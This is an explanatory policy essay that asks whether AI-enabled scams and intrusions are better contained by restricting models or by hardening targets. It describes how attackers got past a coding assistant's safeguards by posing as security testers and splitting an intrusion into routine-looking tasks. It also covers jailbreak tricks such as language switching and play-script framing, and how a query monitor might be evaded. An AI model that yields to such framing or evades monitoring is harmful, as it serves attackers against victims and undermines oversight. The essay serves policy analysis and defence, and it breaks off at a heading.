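# Should AI-enabled harms be contained by hardening targets or by restricting AI models?

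## Two places to stop an AI-enabled attack

Criminals and state-backed hackers use artificial intelligence (AI) models to trick people into sending money and to break into computer systems. Defenders can stop these attacks at the source or at the target. At the source, the company that supplies the model can limit what it does and who can use it. The target is whatever the attacker is trying to harm, such as a payment system, a piece of software, a company network or a person on the phone. Restrictions at the source burden AI companies and their legitimate users. The work of protecting targets falls to banks, phone companies, software makers and the organisations that run the software, and when none of them acts, the victim usually bears the loss. Following two attacks step by step makes the choice easier to judge.

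### A scam with a cloned voice

Suppose a scammer calls a man while his daughter is at work and imitates her with a voice clone, which is speech that an AI model generates to sound like a particular person. The man hears what sounds like his daughter in tears, saying she has had an accident and needs $5,000 for a lawyer within the hour.

To make it, the criminal first needed a recording of her, perhaps from a video on social media. The online platform or the daughter could have kept strangers from seeing the video. The criminal then uploaded the recording to a voice-cloning service. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from each speaker's answers to two prompts. They reported that instant cloning cost as little as $5 a month. The AI provider, the company that develops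 a model and offers it to users, could have asked for proof that the daughter agreed, or kept a record tying the clone to a paying customer.

The father next received a call that showed his daughter's name, because callers can falsify ("spoof") the number that appears on the recipient's screen. *It Really Worked!*, a small study of seven pairs of people who knew each other, also combined a familiar cloned voice with a trusted number. The phone company could have blocked the call, and the authorities sometimes expect phone companies to do so. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the political consultant Steven Kramer received a $6 million fine for his part, and that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, received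 a $1 million fine.

The father could have hung up and called his daughter back. That costs nothing, but it relies on a frightened man stopping to question whether he is really hearing from his daughter.

He pays instead. This makes it an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraud in which the criminal deceives the victim into sending the money himself. His bank has the next chance to stop the scam, but the chance is poor. Fraud detection usually looks for signs such as a stolen password or an unfamiliar device. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that in an APP scam those signals look legitimate because the real customer is making the payment. The money then goes into a mule account. The criminals recruited its owner, perhaps with a fake job offer, and the owner may not know what the account is for. The bank that holds the mule account could still freeze the money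 before the criminals move it on.

### An intrusion through a software flaw

The second attack exploits a software flaw, so it needs no conversation with a victim. A company runs a program on a server that anyone on the internet can reach, and a flaw in the program lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The software maker could have caught the flaw before release. Once somebody finds it, the maker writes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. A patch protects a system only after the operator, the organisation that runs the system, installs it. Until then, attackers can use the published patch to locate the flaw.

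The attacker has an AI model scan the internet for unpatched machines and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. At both points the AI provider could block the request or close the account. The server's operator could have taken it off the public internet or installed the patch before the attack. Once inside, the attacker collects passwords, uses them to reach other machines on the network, copies the customer database and demands money not to publish it. The operator can still limit the damage by dividing the network into sections, giving each account access only to what it needs, and watching for large outgoing transfers. Unlike the father in the first attack, the customers in the database can't help stop this one at any step.

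### Capability restriction, hardening and the misuse chain

A *capability restriction* limits what an AI model will do, who may use it, or whether its developer releases it. *Hardening a target* makes a system, organisation or person harder to harm, whatever tools the attacker has. For example, a software patch works equally well whether the hacker has no AI or the best model available. Blocking a model from writing exploits does not stop a hacker who can write them unaided or with another model.

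Restrictions depend heavily on how the provider distributes the model. The provider of a closed model keeps its numerical parameters (the "weights") on computers it controls, and customers send their requests there. This lets the provider apply safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. When a developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the most capable models are all closed, and that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, have historically trailed by around six months to a year. Rescorla concludes that sophisticated users will get hold of a capable model whatever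 the closed providers do, so policy has to address the consequences of misuse.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide the route from a model to a harm into three stages, which they call the misuse chain. An attacker acquires the capabilities, the misuse then causes harm by some route, and afterwards somebody deals with the offender and the victim. The measures from the two attacks fit into it like this:

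| Stage | Cloned-voice scam | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: keep the means from the attacker | Cloning service demands the speaker's consent; banks shut mule accounts | AI provider blocks exploit-writing or bans the account |
| Harm mitigation: prevent or shrink the damage | Phone company blocks the call; bank delays the payment; father rings back | Software maker issues a patch and operator installs it; operator divides the network |
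| Harm response: act afterwards | Police pursue the caller; bank refunds the father | Police pursue the hackers; operator compensates its customers |

Catching and punishing offenders belongs in the bottom row, separate from restriction and hardening. It works mainly by deterrence, which is weak for organised online fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which criminals build an online relationship over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. It cites an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators are ever caught.

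The rows do not correspond exactly to restriction and hardening. The first stage includes non-AI things that an attacker needs, so mule accounts are in the top row even though closing them hardens the payment system and restricts no model. The third stage includes rules about who bears a loss, which apply after the harm but can also lead to hardening beforehand. Anderljung and Hazell mention the American law that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security.

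*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter summary by Anderljung and Hazell, favors intervening at later stages where that is enough, because measures close to the model tend to block legitimate use as well (the misuse-use tradeoff). The provider often lacks the context to tell legitimate use from misuse. A question about the best way to hack a certain network may come from a criminal, or from a professional looking for weaknesses to repair. Like the provider, the bank sees only part of the scam, and a transfer from a customer's own phone looks like ordinary banking.

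### What AI adds to deception

The clearest change is that attacks cost less. Spear phishing means writing to one chosen person, using details from that person's life, to get them to click a link or give up a password. Traditionally, it took research and careful writing for every target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the price of an AI-written message at $0.002 to $0.004, or at most $4,000 for a million of them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fully automated spear phishing got 54% of recipients to click, matching human experts and far exceeding the 12% for ordinary phishing.

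The same is happening with speech. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 4,100 American adults heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call and said whether they would do as the caller wanted. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might, rising to 36% for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress, the closest match to the call above. Some of the AI voices did about as well as human callers. Because no money was at stake and the figures include people who were unsure, they are a better guide to which scams work than to how many people would pay.

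The same researchers estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour doing this work, while the profitable AI systems would earn only $1 to $3 an hour, after around 260 hours of development. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because many scammers do not pay American wages. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom the syndicates had forced to type messages to victims. Part of AI's appeal for those syndicates is that it doesn't require a building full of workers, which the police could raid.

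Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people worked on the early stages of the scam, approaching strangers and winning their trust by text. They then tested whether an AI could do that job. For a week, 22 participants chatted with a human operator and an AI agent, believing both were human. The AI got 46% of them to comply with a request and the human got 18%, a difference of only about six people. The study is good evidence that an AI can keep up the deception for a week, but much weaker evidence that it is more than twice as persuasive as a person.

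The victim might not notice that a voice is cloned. In experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or artificial, they correctly identified clones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the listeners did not know the speakers personally, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that clones may be less convincing to partners and friends, who remember the speaker's voice well. A father might well do better than a stranger if he is calm enough to listen carefully.

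AI has done less to reduce the cost of reaching people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that getting content in front of an audience often costs more than producing it. Their point is about manipulation in general, but it also applies to the scam. The call still has to cross a phone network and the money still has to reach an account, and producing the voice more cheaply doesn't lower the cost of either step.

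### What AI adds to intrusion

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a programming tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and use it to get in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes, mostly on reading the findings and approving the break-in. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and required five to twenty minutes of the operator's time.

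The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, and by cutting the attack into tasks that each looked routine. Their other tools were overwhelmingly ordinary open-source security programs. The hackers had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

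Since then the method has reached people with far fewer resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes cases involving lone criminals and a political activist as well as state espionage. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware and to rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic found no such activity on its stronger models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from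 low-risk ones.

Many of the weaknesses exploited were mistakes that developers had been making since long before AI, such as leaving access keys in published code. One ShinyHunters operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for these keys. The keys, along with others from the code-sharing site GitHub, gave the operator a way into most of the organisations in the confirmed breaches. AI made it practical to search on this scale, but removing the keys from the code would have stopped the intruder with or without AI.

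Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only how its own models are used. Case studies also can't show what the same people would have achieved without AI. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and states use AI in their operations, but they left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because causation is hard to establish. The cases since then make such an increase more likely, but they don't measure it.

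### What the official loss figures leave open

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Losses rose 26% from 2024, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the total. The largest losses in IC3's ranking were $8.6 billion from investment scams and $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Data breaches at organisations, the category closest to the second attack above, accounted for $435 million.

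The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 data. It recorded 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The 4% is an unreliable measure of AI's share of the damage. It depends on complaints that mention AI, and a victim who never suspected a clone has no reason to mention one. The FBI acknowledges that the number may be too low. It could also be too high, since some of these victims would have lost the same money to a human caller. The average AI-related complaint involves about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints, but that may only be because so many of the losses came from investment scams, which can take a victim's savings without AI. Much fraud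 also goes unreported. And when a foreign state copies a government agency's files, as the group in the 2025 campaign set out to do, there may be no dollar loss to report.

The size of AI's contribution remains unknown, although its direction is fairly clear, and defenders are already working in both places. When Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign, it banned the accounts and notified affected organisations, which could then repair their systems. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, kept prevention as a priority but added a separate section on hardening society, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. Weakness in one place can also undermine defences in the other. Anthropic found that a ShinyHunters attacker had run further attacks for about three weeks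 using a victim's AI access key, so a check on the customer's identity would have pointed to the victim rather than the attacker. Since the two approaches can be combined, the dispute is over which should come first, how much legitimate use a restriction may block, and whether the AI provider, the bank, the software maker or the scam victim should pay.

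## The case for restricting what AI models will do

One argument for restricting AI models is that only a handful of companies run the most capable ones, while the possible targets include every organisation with a server and everyone with a phone. If one provider reliably stops its model from writing exploits, attackers cannot use that model to write exploits for any of those servers, including the ones whose operators never install patches. Hardening the same servers requires each operator to act separately.

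Attackers also choose their targets, so they can go where protection is worst. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues this about critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Operators there often leave known flaws open for years, a delay called patch lag. Some run systems that can't be interrupted for updates. Others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, or on old versions that are the only ones compatible with their equipment. An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, so defenders have to fix them all. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better.

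Some damage also takes years to repair or can't be undone. A bank can refund a man who sent $5,000 to a scammer. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Data theft is a milder case, but nobody can ensure that the thief deletes every copy.

Providers can notice attacks that look minor to each victim. In the 2025 espionage campaign, each of the roughly 30 organisations could see only the activity on its own network, while Anthropic could see the same group targeting all of them.

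The last premise is about fairness. The provider, unlike the scam victim, chose to release the capability and profits from it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the law presume developers partly responsible when malicious use of their models causes significant harm, which would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards. This premise is a more direct argument for making providers compensate victims than for restricting models, because a provider could pay compensation and leave its model unchanged.

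The premises about patch lag and permanent damage apply much better to an attack on a power grid than to a cloned-voice scam. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Most fraud falls into a third group, where the technology favours attackers but the harm stays local, and they call the answer for that group debatable.

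### The misuse-use tradeoff

Although Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures, they point out that societies do sometimes restrict the means of causing harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers ingredients as well as finished weapons, and drone makers program their products to stop at the edge of certain areas. To decide when an AI capability deserves similar treatment, they multiply two ratios:

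$$\text{Value ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average benefit of a use}}$$

$$\text{Targetedness ratio} = \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on a caught misuse}}{\text{average effect on a caught use}}$$

The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it. (The paper's verbal definition of the targetedness ratio has the fraction the other way up, but its equation puts misuse on top, as here.)

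Suppose a million people ask a model for help with security code, and 1,000 of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else would stop 900 attackers and refuse 9,990 legitimate users, or about 11 for each attacker stopped. If a refusal costs a legitimate user $20 in lost time, the filter is worth having as long as stopping an attacker prevents more than $222 of harm on average.

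All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 1 in 10,000 users is an attacker, the same filter refuses about 111 legitimate users for each attacker it stops. It also matters whether blocked attackers give up. If three-quarters of the 900 continue with another model, the filter stops only 225 and refuses about 44 legitimate users for each one, which raises the break-even point to $888. Suppose a tenth of the attackers would have succeeded and stolen $5,000 each, an average of $500 per attacker. The filter is then worth having if blocked attackers give up, but not if three-quarters of them switch to another model.

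Anderljung and Hazell conclude that a restriction is more likely to be warranted when measures at later stages don't work well enough, misuse would do great harm, and the restriction can target misuse precisely. They give the example of nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that governments limit access to them instead. An app built to remove people's clothes in photographs does more harm than good, so blocking it entirely is a net benefit. A drug-discovery model may do more good than harm, but the possible harm is severe enough to justify spending heavily on a precise restriction. The most precise measures often block nothing. For example, marking a model's outputs so that others can trace them barely affects ordinary users and helps whoever has to deal with the misuse later.

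Anderljung and Hazell's toxin example meets all these conditions. In 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, and reversed that penalty. Within hours, the program, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Protecting a whole population from unknown poisons is very hard. If a provider kept such a model on its own computers, it could block the most toxic results and let scientists working on countermeasures apply for access. Even here, Anderljung and Hazell think that checks on companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more than restrictions on the model.

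Spear phishing fits the conditions badly. A fraudulent email can read just like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to stop one would often block the other. Anderljung and Hazell would still have providers log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them. But they suggest that the most effective measures may be at the receiving end, such as scanning incoming mail for addresses that imitate those of the recipient's contacts. For written scams, then, their argument mostly supports hardening. Voice cloning may be an exception, because the service can ask for proof that the speaker agreed, which most legitimate customers can supply and scammers usually can't.

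### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and propose a nonproliferation programme modelled on the controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It covers the chips that run AI models, the models' weights, and what users can get the models to do.

*Compute security* means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and inspectors would check that the recipient still had them. A chip can also work out its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points. That is enough to tell which country it is in, and it could shut itself down if it were somewhere it wasn't allowed to be.

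*Information security* protects model weights from theft and leaks. The proposal calls for enough security to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who would publish the weights on principle. It doesn't aim to keep out the most capable states, because that could take years and cause American companies to lose many of their foreign researchers. It also calls for an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

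*AI security* is their term for safeguards on models the public can use, including refusals, filters and identity checks. They expect every layer to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch what it misses. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a weapon is classified.

The programme fits terrorism much better than ordinary crime. A scammer who uses a voice-cloning service needs no high-end chips or stolen weights, so only the programme's safeguards affect him. Hendrycks and colleagues present nonproliferation as a way to give governments time to make infrastructure more resilient, not as a permanent measure.

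### How each restriction works

The earliest way to restrict a model is to remove material on a dangerous subject from its training data, so that the model never learns it. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes doing this for virology and related biology, and giving vetted customers who need those subjects a separate model. Prompts can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. But the main model then can't help vaccine researchers with these subjects any more than it can help terrorists. The method also works poorly for hacking, because a model that is good at writing software already knows much of what it takes to attack it. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, notes that many such methods hide the knowledge without deleting it.

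A developer can instead leave the knowledge in and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of good responses or scores from human reviewers. Whether the model refuses then depends on what the user types, which may be false. The hackers in the 2025 campaign exploited this by posing as a security firm. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes other tricks, called jailbreaks, such as switching to another language or presenting a request as part of a play script.

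Filters add a separate check. Providers usually run smaller AI models, called classifiers, that read the user's requests and the main model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, other malware and sabotage of physical systems. The filter blocks all of it.
- **High-risk dual use:** writing exploits, or breaking into a network to test it. Security professionals do this every day, but the filter blocks it.
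- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other tools can already find. The filter allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign:** installing patches, analysing logs and fixing known flaws. The filter should allow these, though it sometimes blocks them by mistake.

Some harmless requests are blocked deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, in which the filter stops requests that are probably innocent so that fewer disguised attacks get through. In biology, the margin was at first so wide that the filter blocked almost every question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a later revision cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Filters also have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the models they guard, and Wybitul warns that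 attackers can exploit this gap in capability. Fable 5's cyber filters do not cover fraud that involves no malware.

Account monitoring looks for patterns over many requests, so it can work even when each check is weak. Redwood Research gives an example in which staff can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and a skilled attacker's query has a 5% chance of being among them. If building a biological weapon takes 100 queries, the provider has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching the attacker before the work is finished. It could then ban the account and call the police.

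The calculation assumes that each query has an independent chance of being detected. An attacker who found wording that fooled the monitor every time would be much more likely to escape detection, and Redwood Research's plan relies on banning people before they have had enough attempts to find it. Monitoring can miss more queries in cybercrime before serious harm results, because AI mainly helps criminals by supplying cheap labour in bulk. Redwood Research roughly estimates that limiting criminal queries to under 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million. But monitoring covers only one company's service, and a banned criminal can open another account unless the provider checks applicants' identities.

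Withholding a model is the bluntest restriction. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model after tests showed critical hacking abilities. If nobody outside the company can use a model, attackers can't get to it by fooling a public filter or stealing customer accounts. But the model can't help defenders either, and the protection weakens once somebody else releases a comparable one. Anthropic considered withholding Fable 5 because of the biology risk, but estimated that this would delay general access by weeks or months, and released it with the very broad filter instead.

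### When the request comes from a defender

A filter's mistakes especially affect the people who protect computer systems. Penetration testers break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they ask a model for the same things a criminal would. In the worked example, many of the 9,990 refused users would probably be doing this kind of work. Axios reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. If a refusal keeps a tester from finding a flaw that a criminal later uses, the restriction has made that system less safe.

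Wybitul replies that the provider can find out who is asking. In the paper's example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might a terrorist who has split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking ones. The provider can't tell them apart from the wording. Wybitul would have the model refuse such questions by default and answer users who have proved their identity or qualifications. A basic identity check costs less than $2 per user.

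If the provider requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing and many gain. Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely does burden legitimate users, but Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

Identity checks could greatly reduce wrongful refusals in the worked example. If they cleared 90% of the wrongly refused users but also let through 5% of the blocked attackers, the filter would refuse 999 legitimate users and stop 855 attackers. That is about 1.2 legitimate users refused for each attacker stopped, instead of 11.

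In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described proposals of this kind as hypothetical. By October 2026 they were in commercial use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers of access:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals with a government photo ID; organisations with a business registration |
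| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations with evidence of security work, such as accreditation; up to 75 users |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government; up to 25 users |

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier loosens the safeguards on a general model, and its Red tier gives access to a model built for cybersecurity.

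An identity check establishes who opened an account, but it is weaker evidence of what that person intends or who is using the account now. The ShinyHunters attacker, for example, used a victim's access key. Anthropic therefore requires Defense members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier. It also requires most members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) notes that the company may know less about users who reach its models through another firm's platform. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

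The checks have drawbacks for honest users too. Wybitul warns that linking people's names to their questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that requiring certificates that only some countries issue would shut out researchers in other countries.

Identity checks are less useful for telling scammers from honest users than for telling malicious hackers from security professionals. A penetration tester can show a certificate, but someone who wants help with a persuasive email has no equivalent. For scams, checks are useful mainly because they give the police a name to follow up and may deter people who don't want to leave one.

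## The case for hardening the targets

People who would rather protect the targets also often use the persuasive email as an example. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that phishing emails are ordinary emails. One might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that she needs to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the attacker never has to show the model. A manager with a real deadline could ask for the same email, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

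Anderljung and Hazell noticed the same overlap, but Narayanan and Kapoor go further and conclude from it that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but an attacker who asks for an ordinary email doesn't need a jailbreak, and no amount of training can teach a model to detect a purpose that appears nowhere in the request. Mail scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

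As McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, traditional safety engineers already assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout and the speed limits. By contrast, researchers who study the most advanced AI models usually look at what a model can do in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect account monitoring to work better than refusals. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others where people use it, and that neither place should be ruled out in advance. The exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allow bring the two positions closer than their titles suggest.

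The argument is stronger for scams than for hacking, because a provider learns much more from a request for ransomware than from a request for an email about a deadline. But the provider can lack context in hacking cases too, since the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign split their attack into tasks that each looked routine.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call their alternative resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main evidence is the history of the internet. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, once caused billions of dollars in damage. The response was to make computers harder to attack, without restricting who could have one. Software makers paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested code automatically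 and got better at patching.

Some of the automated tools were themselves dangerous. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

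This history is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage. The comparison with fuzzers is also incomplete, because a skilled person has to turn the fault a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas Claude did both steps in the 2025 campaign. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models' ability to find software flaws added little risk, but they accept in the later essay that AI may again give attackers the advantage for a time.

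Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose a nonproliferation programme like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, the urgent task is to harden targets before the capability spreads. A government that wanted more time would need to control open-weight models and approve releases, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat those controls.

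Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion from the spread of open-weight models. Retraining such a model to stop refusing requests only slightly reduces its ability, and versions altered this way are already easy to find. At most, restrictions force a well-funded attacker to run a slightly weaker model on his own computers, so policy has to limit the damage he can do with it.

Even so, Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in software security and may do so for some time. The argument also applies mainly to sophisticated attackers, since a filter may still stop a petty criminal who has only ever used a chatbot.

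### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find these measures. It defines adaptation as reducing harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. The paper compares this to climate policy, where countries can cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that still happens.

The case for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of training AI models. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, another company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used for GPT-3. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to restrict a given capability has to supervise more and smaller developers.

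"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation by when it acts. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, *defence* keeps the use from succeeding, and *remedy* reduces the damage once it has succeeded. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff in order to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign state.

To avoid the attack, the manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. A credible threat of prosecution is also a form of avoidance, but a weak one where the police catch so few online criminals. To defend itself, the manufacturer could train staff to recognise phishing and flag suspicious emails. It could also let only a few people open the designs, and only with a colleague's approval, so that one deceived employee couldn't give the thief access.

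Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a weapons manufacturer could plant false documents among its real designs, so that if a thief steals and sells them, the buyer can't tell which to trust. Building a weapon also takes unwritten knowledge, so the government could make working for the buyer less attractive to the manufacturer's experts. Neither measure requires knowing which AI model the thief used.

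### Measures that work with or without AI

Most of the measures in this table come from Rescorla, Bernardi and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan. The last column shows whether each measure would still be useful if the attacker had no AI.

| Measure | Against an attacker with AI | Against an attacker without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | | |
| Mail scanners and lists of malicious addresses | Catch the bad link in an AI-written email | Catch the same link in a handwritten one |
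| Authentication of callers' numbers | Exposes a cloned voice on a spoofed number | Exposes a human impostor on a spoofed number |
| Remote identity checks, such as a mobile driving licence | Ask for proof that a cloned voice can't supply | Ask for proof that a good actor can't supply |
| Approval by a second employee | One person fooled by a deepfake can't act alone | Neither can one who took a bribe |
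| **Cyber** | | |
| Automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws | Find flaws before an attacker's AI does | Find them before a human hacker does |
| Rewriting old code in a safer language | Removes whole types of flaw | Removes the same flaws |
| Running untrusted code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer) | Keeps AI-written malware off the work computer | Keeps any other malware off it |
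| Giving each account and AI tool only the access it needs | Limits how far an automated intruder can go | Limits a human intruder or a careless employee |
| Backup power and drills for restarting the grid | Keep a hospital open after an attack | Keep it open after a storm |

Detectors that try to recognise AI-generated media would fail this test, because they do nothing about people who lie without using AI. Rescorla also reports that the best detectors have extremely high error rates.

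Phone companies can authenticate a caller's number with STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the network attaches a digital signature to the call. In the cloned-voice scam, this could have warned the father that the call wasn't coming from his daughter's phone. But the scammer could have called from another number and had the cloned voice say she had lost her phone. So Rescorla also recommends technology that identifies the caller by name, and phone screens that clearly mark unauthenticated calls.

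AI has made some kinds of hardening much easier. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can read or overwrite memory they shouldn't touch, and attackers exploit these errors. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them, but rewriting a large program used to take too much work. Rescorla describes how the makers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's Fable model to move it to Rust in less than two weeks. Bun wasn't written in C or C++, so this is only indirect evidence that AI can do the same for the oldest software. That much new code is also hard to check by hand, and Rescorla considers it an open question whether large rewrites will improve security.

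Hardening takes time, and an attacker may get in before a patch is installed. Some measures also depend on someone having a financial reason to adopt them, as a bank does when it has to refund its customers' scam losses.

### The Binance theft

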